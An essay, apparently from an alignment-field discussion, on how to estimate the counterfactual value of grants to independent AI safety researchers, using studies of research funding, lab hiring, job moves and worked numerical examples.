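Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt also compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off for early-career grants in the Netherlands. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the winners later received more than twice as much research funding as the losers. This was partly because the winners had more resources for further applications, and partly because the losers stopped competing.

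The Dutch result is about funding, which can increase without the research getting better. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British applicants, found that winners later brought in more research income but overall had no other advantage in academic output. Women who won did improve their citations compared with women who didn't. This is a reason not to treat a string of grants as proof of an alignment researcher's quality. A researcher with three LTFF grants might have been no better at the start than someone who narrowly missed the first one.

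Heyard and Hottenrott analysed 20,476 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation between 2005 and 2019, along with the reviewers' scores. They addressed selection with two methods other than regression discontinuity. The first was a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives every researcher a personal baseline, so that people who always publish a lot don't make the grants look effective. The second was matching. They estimated each researcher's chance of winning from personal and institutional characteristics, then paired every winner with an unsuccessful applicant from the same year who had a similar chance and a similar score. Both methods aim to estimate what the winners would have published without the grant.

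They found that winners published about one more article a year than comparable losers in each of the three years after funding. That is about three extra articles in three years, compared with one in five years for the NIH. Several things could explain the difference. The Swiss foundation provides by far the largest share of universities' external research funding in Switzerland, so a scientist it rejects has fewer places to turn. The mix of fields also differs. And some selection bias may remain in the Swiss figure, because matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as how determined an applicant is.

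Results elsewhere vary widely. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on the output of young medical researchers in Russia. It adds that there is no direct evidence from randomised studies that grants make researchers more productive. Thelwall and colleagues mention a Dutch study in economics and social science where grant winners did substantially worse than rejected applicants with similar scores.

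None of the three main studies provides an estimate that could be used for the effect of an LTFF grant. That effect could be much bigger for people without a university salary, or small if most applicants have good alternatives.

### Whether alignment funders could do the same

The Long-Term Future Fund had some of what regression discontinuity requires. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others sometimes added their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold that depended partly on the budget. In a November 2023 post, the fund described promising applications that it had turned down for lack of money. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, when the fund raised it to 2.9. An application that scored 2.7 would have succeeded in the spring of 2023 but not in August, for reasons that had little to do with the applicant.

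But the scores were informal. The managers were mostly judging whether an application would reach the threshold, and they didn't score the clear cases precisely. Regression discontinuity can still work, because it relies on the close cases. The harder problem is that the managers knew the threshold when they gave their scores. A manager who wanted to fund somebody could give a 3.0 instead of a 2.8, and the people just above the threshold would then be the managers' favourites. Comparing applications with the same score before and after a change in the threshold has a similar weakness. If managers scored with the current threshold in mind, applications that got a 2.7 in April and a 2.7 in August may not be equally good.

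The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is also one of several funders in this area. In 2023 its managers named Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund as others. The LTFF's *The grant decision boundary* gives fictionalised versions of borderline applications, including some from people with partial funding from elsewhere or papers at major machine learning venues. Another applicant had a full-time job in industry and wanted $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a sparse autoencoder with readable programs. Applicants like these have alternatives, so a rejection from the LTFF might not stop their research.

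When the LTFF closed, it passed almost all its applications, with the applicants' permission, to Lightcone Commons, a new platform run by Habryka's organisation. Several funders use the platform to choose from the same pool, and if more than one wants to support a project, they split the cost, according to EA Funds. One funder's rejection is therefore less likely to leave someone without a grant. But a shared platform could also make it easier to record who paid whom, which is the information needed to adjust for other grants.

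A funder that wanted to know the effect of its grants could hold a lottery among its borderline applicants. Managers couldn't favor anyone, because chance would decide. If they couldn't tell which of these applications were better, choosing at random would hardly lower the quality of the grants. The lottery would still need a lot of people.

### How many applicants a test would need

Suppose that 30% of borderline applicants would produce good alignment research within three years without a grant, and that 45% would with one. This would be a large effect, with half as many successes again. In a lottery with two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

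n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if grants make no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it's real (80% power). With rates of 30% and 45%, n = 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 people per group. If the grant raised the success rate to only 35%, each group would need nearly 1,400 people. Regression discontinuity needs more people than a lottery because the evaluator has to estimate the slopes of two lines as well as the jump between them.

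The LTFF made 263 grants in its busy year to March 2023. In the May 2021 report, only six of 27 grants paid individuals to do technical alignment research, and at that rate about 58 of the 263 would have. If a fifth of those were close to the threshold, the fund would add about 12 suitable grantees a year and take nearly 14 years to reach 160. The NIH is so large that Wang and colleagues had more than 500 people on each side of its threshold.

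Small numbers are even more of a problem if a few grants produce most of the value, as the founders of the Transformative AI Fund expect. In a count of successes, a modest forum post counts as much as the first work on activation steering. An evaluator could measure the total value of the research instead, but then the result could depend on which group one exceptional person landed in by chance. Several funders could reach 160 sooner by pooling their applicants, if they agreed on what counts as success before the results came in.

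### Lab hiring as a second filter

Researchers who win a grant and then apply to a lab go through selection again. A fellowship that OpenAI funds for outside safety researchers gives some idea of what labs look for. It prioritises research ability, technical judgement and the capacity to carry out a project, and it requires letters of reference but no particular qualifications (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, 2026).

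These criteria are close to the ones the LTFF's managers used, though a fellowship isn't a permanent job and labs may weigh other things when they hire. If a fund and a lab rely on the same blog posts and referees, grantees will get lab jobs more often than rejected applicants do, even if the grants have no effect.

Suppose labs look at what each of the 100 applicants has produced and hire everyone who meets some minimum.

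| Minimum output for a job | Grantees hired | Other applicants hired | Gap in average output among those hired | Hires due to a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 30 of 30 | 6 of 70 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 10 units | 24 of 30 | 6 of 70 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 11 units | 24 of 30 | 0 of 70 | No comparison | 24 |

Even when labs hire most of the grantees, the grants could have caused all of the hires or none of them. When the minimum is 10 units, labs hire 80% of the grantees and 9% of the other applicants, but the 24 grantees they hire would all have produced 10 units without a grant, so they would have got the jobs anyway. When the minimum is 11, labs again hire 80% of the grantees, but every hire is due to a grant because nobody reaches 11 without one.

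Studying only the people labs hired leads to a different error. With a minimum of 4 units, labs hire all 30 grantees and the six strong applicants the fund missed. Among all applicants, 80% of the grantees were strong, compared with 9% of the rest. Among those hired, 80% of the former grantees are strong, compared with 100% of the rest. A lab manager who compared the two groups of hires would conclude that the fund prefers weaker researchers, even though it is good at finding strong ones.

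The reversal happens because strong researchers can reach the minimum without a grant, while ordinary ones need one. So anyone at the lab who never had a grant must be strong. Statisticians call this collider bias. When two things each help people get into a group, looking only inside the group distorts the relationship between them and can make one look like a substitute for the other.

The same restriction hides most of the grant effect. Former grantees at the lab have produced 10.4 units on average and the others 10, a gap of 0.4. By the equation at the start, that gap is a grant effect of 2 plus a selection bias of −1.6. The bias is negative because the 30 former grantees would have averaged 8.4 without their grants. With a minimum of 10 units, the gap among those hired equals the true effect, but only because the example has two levels of ability and everyone hired is strong.

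Wang and colleagues concluded that a similar filter may explain part of the strong record of the near misses who stayed in the NIH system. Similarly, a researcher whom the LTFF rejected but a lab later hired probably has some other advantage over a former grantee at the same lab, such as unusual persistence or programming skill.

Labs want different things from the people they hire, and researchers can turn down offers. Someone who cares most about setting their own agenda may decline a job that a less independent colleague would take, so a list of lab employees could leave out some of the people who did best on grants. Comparing researchers who had equally good offers would solve part of this problem but still leave out everyone who never got an offer. To estimate the grants' effect, an evaluator has to start from everyone who applied for a grant and treat a lab job as one possible outcome.

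## What the same people would have done in a lab job from the start

A former grantee who does well at a lab might have produced more if she had started there, because she would have had colleagues, computing power and a salary from the first day. But without the grant, she might instead have started a doctorate, taken an unrelated job, or carried on with her research unpaid.

### One career and four alternatives

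Ben, another invented researcher, spends two years on grants, producing 3 units of useful research a year, and then four years at a lab, producing 8 a year. His total is 38 units. The table compares this with four other ways he could have spent those six years. If he never gets a lab job, he continues on grants at 3 units a year.

| Instead of taking the grant, Ben... | Expected output | Value of the grant |
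|---|---|---|
| joins the lab at once, producing 6 units a year for two years and 8 a year after that | 44 | −6 |
| spends four years on a doctorate at 3 units a year, then joins the lab | 28 | +10 |
| does unpaid research at 1 unit a year beside a job for two years, then has a 75% chance of joining the lab | 27 | +11 |
| does unrelated work for two years, then has a 50% chance of joining the lab | 16 | +22 |

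Taking the grant loses 6 units only if a lab would have hired Ben at the start, and he may not have known whether one would. Suppose he must choose between applying for a grant he is sure to get and applying to the lab, and he goes into unrelated work if the lab rejects him. The lab is then the better choice only if his chance of getting in, p, is above about 79%, since 44p + 16(1 − p) exceeds 38 only when p is greater than 22/28. If he can apply to the lab first and still take the grant after a rejection, he should do so however low his chance of getting in.

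### How many lab jobs there were

Few people could have started at a lab between 2019 and 2022, because labs employed few safety researchers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) puts 20 technical safety researchers at DeepMind, 20 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic, out of 277 worldwide. These figures are rough, and the ranges for the three labs add up to between 15 and 150 people. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* puts the worldwide total in 2022 between 76 and 536 full-time equivalents, with a mean of 196. The field was smaller in earlier years, with published estimates of about 50 people in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021.

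These figures count existing staff rather than job openings. The 2022 estimate also models earlier years by assuming each organisation grew at a steady rate from its founding. On that assumption, DeepMind added two safety researchers a year and OpenAI about three, so labs opened roughly five new posts a year in 2019 and 2020. Real hiring comes in bursts, and labs also have to replace people who leave, so five is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. But the LTFF paid four individuals to do independent alignment research in its April 2019 round alone. If all four had wanted lab jobs instead, they would have needed most of that year's estimated new posts.

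Anthropic's founding in 2021 added about 15 jobs, although some went to people from OpenAI. By 2025, there were about 600 technical safety jobs worldwide, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Starting out in a lab job is therefore a more realistic alternative for recent grantees than for the people whose success stories donors hear most often.

There is little evidence about what particular researchers would have done. Shimi was looking for a permanent position when he got his grant, and Turner was in the middle of a doctorate. The fund's published reasons for supporting Wentworth, Smith and Cunningham concern their research and don't show whether they had applied to labs or held an offer. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Ryan Kidd of MATS points out that a fellowship pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time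 job at a leading safety organisation, so the best people would presumably take such a job at once if they could get one.

That's plausible for someone who wants a job, but not for people who would rather choose their own problems or who never thought of applying. In a comment on his essay *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo writes that he left DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige than he did later. He went to a university, so he wasn't an independent researcher in the strict sense, but his move shows that some people with a place at a lab prefer to work elsewhere.

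EA Funds says few other funders were making grants in AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017. An applicant the LTFF rejected in 2019 was therefore more likely to end up in unrelated work than one it rejected in 2023, when there were several other places to apply. If so, the fund's early grants had larger effects than its later ones, even if the grantees were no better.

### What researchers say they would have done

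MATS asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme how they might otherwise have spent the winter. They could give more than one answer, and 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, while 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. In the earlier alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have joined MATS without a stipend, so unpaid research was probably a realistic option for some of these people.

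The alumni survey also asked whether the programme had made anything worse, and some people described what they had given up. One would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another would probably have spent the time learning to code. A third likely wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that the move had been good.

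Researchers' accounts of what they would otherwise have done can show which alternatives they had in mind. They are weak evidence about what would have happened, because people give them after learning how things turned out. Someone who now works at Anthropic can easily conclude that she was always employable, and someone who is grateful for a grant may say that it changed everything.

People's memories of their motives are also unreliable. While writing his essay, Ngo was horrified to find that he had strongly downvoted an old post by Shimi about the alignment community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. The vote was recorded at the time, but he reconstructed his reason for it after his opinion of OpenAI had changed a great deal.

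Most of what funders and fellowships know about counterfactuals comes from people's own accounts of what they would have done otherwise. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had got it by asking participants. A funder could easily improve on this by asking applicants, before it decides, which jobs they have applied for and what they will do if rejected. Their answers would still be predictions, but the funder could check rejected applicants' answers against what they went on to do.

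### Whether labs should have hired them sooner

Someone who thinks the independent years were a waste might argue like this:

1. Labs later hired these researchers, who did good work there.
2. They could have done equally good work when they took their first grants, because they were already employable and the independent years taught them nothing they needed.
3. A lab had a post for them and could have seen that they deserved it.
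4. So they would have produced more if a lab had hired them at the start.

The obvious objection to the second premise is that people learn. Ben's time on grants would only have to make him 19% more productive at the lab, raising his output there from 8 units a year to 9.5, for him to produce 44 units in total, the same as if he had started there. When MATS alumni were asked how the programme had helped them get through job applications, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them a record employers could recognise.

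But a lab can teach people too, perhaps faster. The alumni said mentors and peers were the most valuable parts of the programme, and a lab has plenty of both, while a lone grantee may have neither. One alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Deciding what to work on is the skill a person is most likely to learn better alone, and it is what Wentworth means by independence in the broad sense. Nobody seems to have measured whether former grantees are better at it than colleagues who started at the lab.

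The third premise looks weak for 2019 and 2020, when there were so few jobs. Labs would also have struggled to pick the right people. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's comparison of first impressions and later judgements of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating hardly moved on a ten-point scale, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The senior researcher had at first rated one of the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and the other "below average". A lab that hired only those who looked best at the time could easily have turned both away.

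Labs could have created more posts and taken more chances, and perhaps they should have. That doesn't show that the grants were a mistake, because a charitable fund couldn't open a position at DeepMind. When it considered Ben's application, it had to compare the grant with whatever he would do if rejected.

An early lab job might also have sped up AI development, even if the work was meant to help alignment. When Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, John Schulman, one of its senior researchers, was working on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman giving reasons to see it as an alignment project, roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

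Ngo thinks this kind of work was presented as safety research but mostly made AI more capable. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, has defended that research and argues that it wasn't very important for ChatGPT. The disagreement matters for Ben because the lab's advantage comes entirely from the first two years. If his work in those years was worth 3 units a year instead of 6, starting at the lab would have been no better than the grant. A reader who agrees with Ngo might put the figure below zero.

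### Whether labs would have missed their ideas

Defenders of independent research often point to where an idea first appeared. Their argument also needs some premises that they don't always state:

1. A researcher outside the labs had the idea first.
2. Nobody inside a lab was close to it.
3. The researcher wouldn't have developed it as an employee.
4. So without independent research, the labs would have missed the idea, or found it much later.

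People outside a lab can rarely check the second premise, because they see only what the lab publishes. Around 2018, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a long document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that scaling up computing power would drive progress in AI. He never released it. According to Ngo, the closest public equivalents are probably essays by the computer scientist Rich Sutton and the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Someone who knew only those essays might conclude that OpenAI had needed outsiders to point out the importance of scaling.

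The premise is probably false for sparse autoencoders, since Anthropic seems to have been working on the method before Conjecture's interim report appeared. The argument is stronger for activation steering, because there's no similar evidence that a lab was close to developing it.

The pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers, more than a year before it became mainstream. As Ngo understands it, she didn't publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI progress. The idea spread anyway. Her case suggests that people without many resources can see things early, but also that others may arrive at the same idea fairly soon.

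The third premise is easy to overlook. If a lab had hired Ben at the start, it would have employed the person who went on to have the idea. A defender who claims the lab would have missed it has to explain why Ben wouldn't have had the idea there, or wouldn't have had time to pursue it. The best explanation is that employees can't always choose their topics. Ngo says he could have stayed at OpenAI after his team dissolved, but with much less freedom in his research. Turner moved from side effects to steering while on a series of grants, and a manager who had hired him to work on side effects might have objected.

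Even so, some lab teams might have been good places to work for a newcomer with a promising new method. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, tried several approaches to superposition before it settled on sparse autoencoders. The argument is most convincing for research that no lab team was likely to want, such as work on the mathematical foundations of agency. But labs are also less likely to hire people who do that kind of research, so we can learn little from their cases about former grantees who now work at labs.

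### Results that arrive months earlier

Publishing a result that someone else would have reached later adds only the value of having it sooner. Suppose a method would be equally useful in every month of the next five years and have no use after that. If Ben publishes it now and a lab would otherwise have published it in six months, he adds six months of use out of 60, or a tenth of the method's total value, though a byline count would credit him with all of it.

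The fraction is larger if time is short. If AI systems will change so much in two years that the method stops being useful, the same six months are a quarter of its value. Kidd says that the field has only a few years, and that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Others may also start building on the method six months sooner and get their own results earlier. But if they have to wait for something else, such as engineers or access to a larger model, the six months may make no difference.

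In the MATS alumni survey, 14% of respondents said the programme had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. Jesse Hoogland, who helped found the research organisation Timaeus, said that something like its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that the programme had probably accelerated it by more than a year. This is a more modest and more believable claim than saying the agenda wouldn't exist without MATS.

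Far more respondents, 78%, said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The two words cover a wide range of probabilities, and Thomas-Walters criticises MATS for putting them in one category. The average benefit would be much larger if half of these people would have published a year later and the other half never than if all of them would have published within a month or two.

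### The person who would have got the job

When a lab hires Ben, somebody else doesn't get the job. Thomas-Walters says a training programme that helps someone get a job adds a researcher to the field only if two conditions hold: the person would not have got there anyway, and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. None of the 17 programmes in her audit has published anything on the second condition. The same conditions apply to a grant that leads to a lab job.

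Suppose the lab's second choice was Cara, who would have produced 7 units a year to Ben's 8. Over four years, the lab gets 32 units from Ben instead of 28 from Cara, a gain of 4. If Cara then produces 3 units a year elsewhere, the field gains another 12. Ben's availability for the job therefore adds 16 units in total, half of what he produced there.

Displacement can also reverse the comparison with an early lab job. Suppose the lab had only one post in the first two years and room for both Ben and Cara from the third. While Ben was on his grant, Cara held the post. She produced 10 units over the two years and he produced 6, for a total of 16. If Ben had taken the post, he would have produced 12, and Cara would have gone into unrelated work. The grant therefore reduced Ben's output by 6 units but raised the field's by 4, because two people did research instead of one. That advantage disappears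 if the fund would otherwise have given the grant to Cara and she would have done as well on it as Ben did, since the total would then have been 18.

If the post would have stayed empty without Ben, nobody is displaced and the loss of 6 units counts again, so it matters whether labs were short of good people. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that also produced one of the headcounts, reports 15 placements in which an employer hired somebody it wasn't otherwise considering. This is some evidence that finding candidates can help, but the employers might have hired other people who were just as good.

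Displacement is probably common for junior posts now. Weronika Żurek, whose review of talent shortages Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. She thinks the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. In 2019 there were far fewer posts, but also far fewer people with relevant training, so it's hard to say whether a lab that didn't hire Ben would have found someone like Cara.

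### Research that stays inside a lab

Even if nobody else wanted the job, an outsider would have trouble measuring what Ben did in it. A lab may use a researcher's work to test an unreleased model, or keep a method private for commercial reasons. An independent researcher usually has to publish to get another grant.

Suppose Ben publishes everything he does on his grant, and the lab publishes half of what he does there. An outsider sees 6 units from the grant years and 16 from the lab years, 22 in total. If Ben had started at the lab, the outsider would have seen half of 44, which is also 22. The two paths would look equal, even though Ben would have produced 6 more units by starting at the lab. If the lab published less than half of his work, the grant would wrongly look like the better choice.

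An evaluator who compares only publications will tend to underrate lab careers, because labs don't publish all their work. The evaluator can't correct for this by assuming that the unpublished work is good, since some of it stays private because it failed. A lab could let an outside evaluator judge its internal reports by the same standard as public ones.

Some people outside labs hold work back too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute once decided to keep its research private by default because it was worried about making AI more capable. A count of publications leaves out the work it kept private and any good that came from not publishing it.

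### Credit for holding back

A researcher who could speed up AI development and decides not to may have done something valuable, but there's no paper to cite. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He is almost certainly Jan Kulveit, because the other commenters call him Jan, he describes the group's decisions as an insider, and *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024) introduces Kulveit as the group's co-founder and principal investigator.

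Kulveit's example is a retreat that ACS held in early 2023. Members discussed how language models were held back by having no space to think, like the pen and paper people use, and how better software around a model could make it a more capable agent. They thought these were easy ways to make AI more powerful, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to the theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit believes that if ACS had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money.

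He adds that working at a lab can increase the credit a person gets for leaving it. Daniel Kokotajlo became widely known for his integrity after he left OpenAI and warned publicly about AI's risks. Someone who had seen the same problems earlier and never joined would have struggled to get noticed. Ngo replied that communities will be more effective in the long run if they do notice people who turn down jobs.

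It isn't clear how they could do this reliably, because anybody can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept it secret. One commenter suggested posting a hash, a short code computed from a document, which would let the author prove later that the document had existed. Another had considered this but decided against it, because showing that an idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. It's also unclear how much the silence achieved, since other people soon developed similar software for language models. If the restraint at ACS delayed anything, it may have been by only a few months, and it deserves credit for those months.

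Ben's table leaves all this out. If he turned down a lab job in 2019 because he thought the work would speed up dangerous systems, any harm he would have done there should be subtracted from the 44 units. But if Cara took the job and did much the same work, he prevented only the difference between the harm he would have contributed and the harm she did.

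## Whether the researcher or the workplace produces the work

Ben produced 3 units of research a year on grants and 8 a year at the lab. In the example, the lab caused the whole increase, but a real researcher who did better after joining a lab might have improved anyway. Sociologists and economists try to separate the effects of the person and the workplace by studying people who change employers. They reason that a researcher brings her ability with her when she moves, so a sudden change in her output probably comes from the new workplace.

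### How studies of job movers work

The simplest method compares a researcher's work before and after a move, which removes any lasting difference between her and other researchers. But researchers also gain experience, and whole fields start publishing more, so her work could have changed without the move. Most studies therefore take the change among researchers who moved and subtract the change among similar researchers who stayed where they were.

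Suppose a researcher writes one paper in her first year, two in her second and three in her third. She changes jobs in the fourth year, which we leave out because papers from that year could belong to either job. She then writes five, six and seven papers in the next three years. A colleague who never moves averages two papers a year in the first three years and three a year in the last three.

| What we compare | Apparent effect of the new job, in papers a year |
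|---|---|
| Her average before (2) and after (6) | +4 |
| Her rise (4) and her colleague's rise (1) | +3 |
| Her later papers and the ones her earlier trend predicts (5, 6, 7) | 0 |

The last two rows differ because people often move when their prospects are already changing, which is the main weakness of the method. A researcher whose work is going well gets offers, and one whose work has stalled may start looking for another job. The colleague had the same average before the move, but his output was flat while hers was rising. Extending her own trend accounts for this, but it assumes her output would have kept rising. If it would have levelled off at four papers a year, the new job added two.

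There is good evidence that AI researchers move just after a success. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used data on 150,000 computer science researchers to compare authors who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar authors who had papers rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Someone who studies these movers will therefore tend to start measuring them at a high point.

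### Professors who changed departments

Allison and Long (1990), in *Departmental Effects on Scientific Productivity*, asked whether good departments hire the best scientists or help scientists do better work. They followed 179 job changes by chemists, biologists, physicists and mathematicians, and found substantial gains among those who moved to more prestigious departments. This favours the workplace explanation, but the sample is small, and some of those scientists were presumably already improving before they moved.

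Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, looked at a different move, from a doctorate to a first job as a professor. Their data covered 2,453 professors at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs. They paired people up in two ways:

- In one set of pairs, both people worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had trained somewhere more prestigious. That person published no more than the other over the first five years, although they received 301 more citations on average.
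- In the other set, both had similar training and similar records before they were hired, but one got a job at a more prestigious department. That person published 5.1 more papers over five years and received 344 more citations.

These people's current workplace, rather than where they had trained, predicted how much they published. But the person with the more prestigious job published more in only 57% of the pairs.

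Way and colleagues then asked why. A department ten places higher in the ranking hired people who had published only 0.28 more papers over the previous five years, so prestigious departments were not simply hiring much more productive people. Departures were about equally common at every level, so prestigious departments were not getting rid of more people either. The remaining possibility was that good departments make research easier, and professors did publish more where there were more doctoral students per professor. Another matched study, of 778 professors who changed institutions, points the same way. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises that study as attributing the productivity of prestigious universities to their funded labour, which allowed larger research groups.

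Way and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument by elimination. Hiring committees read reference letters and meet candidates, so they may spot promise that doesn't yet show in a publication list. Grantmakers who rely on references from people they trust hope to do the same.

The largest recent study, Yan and Ni's *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026), reaches a different conclusion. It followed 11,535 American professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020, along with more than 200,000 who didn't. Compared with those who stayed, movers published roughly 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year after the move than in the year before it. But their output had already been rising. When Yan and Ni adjusted for each mover's earlier trend, the difference shrank to about 3% on average and never exceeded about 5%, even for moves to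 more prestigious universities. When they matched 6,837 movers with three stayers each, by department, rank, PhD year and earlier output, the effect on publications was under 1%. The clearest change was a rise of about two percentage points in the share of movers' co-authors who were new.

Both results could be right, because the two studies cover different stages of a career. The department affects how easily a new professor can build a research group, while an established professor already has methods and collaborators that can survive a move. Yan and Ni suggest that institutions may matter more in the formative years. The period may matter too. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009) found that in the 1970s, an economist who moved to a top-five university produced the equivalent of 1.68 more pages a year in the field's leading journal, but this advantage had largely disappeared by the 1990s. Economists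 can now work with distant colleagues by email, so they may have less need for good colleagues nearby.

Most alignment grantees are near the start of their careers, which makes them more like the new professors. Like the economists, they can get comments from anywhere in the world, in their case by posting on a forum. But none of these studies includes a change as large as Ben's. Professors who switch universities keep a salary and the right to choose their topics and publish, whereas a grantee who joins a lab gets far more computing power, engineers who can help use it, and a manager. We can therefore infer little about the effect of joining a lab from a near-zero effect of moving between universities.

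Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, checked whether the same people stay productive throughout their careers. They studied 320,000 late-career scientists and found them "heavily locked in to productivity classes early on". That could mean some people are just better at research, or that early success gets people into good workplaces, which keep them productive. Kwiek and Szymula say their data couldn't capture working conditions.

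### Star analysts who changed firms

Evidence from outside science suggests that outstanding people depend on their employers more than their reputations imply. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) studied star security analysts, who write research on companies' shares for investment banks. An earlier version, by Groysberg and Nanda (2004), describes the data as a panel covering 1988 to 1996. Stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years.

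Performance fell most for analysts who went to less capable firms or moved without any of their team. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Those who went to a more capable firm or brought colleagues with them had no significant decline.

Part of the drop may have little to do with moving. Analysts become stars after doing exceptionally well, and exceptional results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that wouldn't explain why the destination mattered so much, unless analysts whose performance was already declining could only get offers from weaker firms.

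An independent researcher hired by a lab usually moves to an employer with greater capabilities, so this study gives no particular reason to expect her work to decline. It gives more reason to worry about a lab researcher who leaves to work alone on a grant. She loses both her team and the lab's equipment, the two conditions under which the analysts did worst. A funder that relies on her lab record could easily overestimate what she will produce. The analogy is weakest for mathematical or conceptual work, because a theorist needs a lab's computers much less than an analyst needs a bank's data and clients.

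### AI researchers who moved into industry

Two studies from 2026 are closer to alignment research. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. It compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved to another academic job. This is better than a comparison with academics who stayed put, because both groups were willing to move. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before they changed jobs.

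Three years after moving to industry, the researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group. They were getting 530% more patents, but from a low base, so their chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. Their earnings were 63% higher.

Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people who move to top firms publish less. They estimate the loss at about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus another 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

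Publications can fall while research grows, so these figures don't show a fall in research. Suppose a professor writes four papers a year, then joins a company where she writes five reports a year but can publish only 1.4 of them on average. She now does a quarter more research but publishes 65% less. People outside the company would see only the fall, just as they couldn't see the work that Ben's lab kept private.

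The quality of published work also seems to fall. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that after researchers moved into industry, their papers tended to become less novel and less influential. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on innovation, gives the study's sample as 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, and reports that the decline grew with time spent in industry. Companies may push researchers towards safer, more commercial problems. They may also keep the most valuable results private, which would make the published papers a poor sample of the work. Some decline from an early peak would also be unsurprising, because young, highly cited researchers were the most likely to move.

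Companies may sometimes hire researchers they have little use for. The International Center for Law & Economics article *Gotta Catch 'Em All* describes a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, who argue that large firms sometimes keep top AI researchers partly so that rivals can't have them. The article introduces the idea with Ronald Coase's warning that economists reach for monopoly explanations when they don't understand a business practice, so their argument is best treated as a hypothesis.

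The warning about secrecy applies well to alignment, but the size of the effect may not. The job changes in the census study all happened before 2019, when labs employed very few alignment researchers. An academic who moves to an ordinary technology company may stop publishing because her new job is to improve a product. AI labs, though, have reasons to publish some safety research, as Anthropic did with its work on sparse autoencoders. Grantees also differ from professors. A professor who moves leaves behind many of the students whose papers carry her name, whereas Ana had no students to lose.

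### Funding that tolerates failure

The studies of professors and analysts mostly concern how much an employer helps people do work they already know how to do. The conditions attached to funding may matter more for work that nobody yet knows how to do. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) compared two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its investigators long appointments and a lot of freedom to change direction. The NIH grants in the comparison had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal.

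The institute picks excellent scientists, so a plain comparison with NIH-funded scientists would suffer from selection bias. To reduce it, the economists estimated how likely each scientist was to win an appointment and gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists who looked like plausible winners. They compared how each group's output changed over time. The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH grantees, and their research moved in new directions.

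This study is the best evidence here in favour of freedom, and people who defend independent alignment research could reasonably cite it. But it covers established scientists who got freedom on top of their laboratories, students and university posts, which grantees usually lack. The appointment also brings prestige, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from freedom alone.

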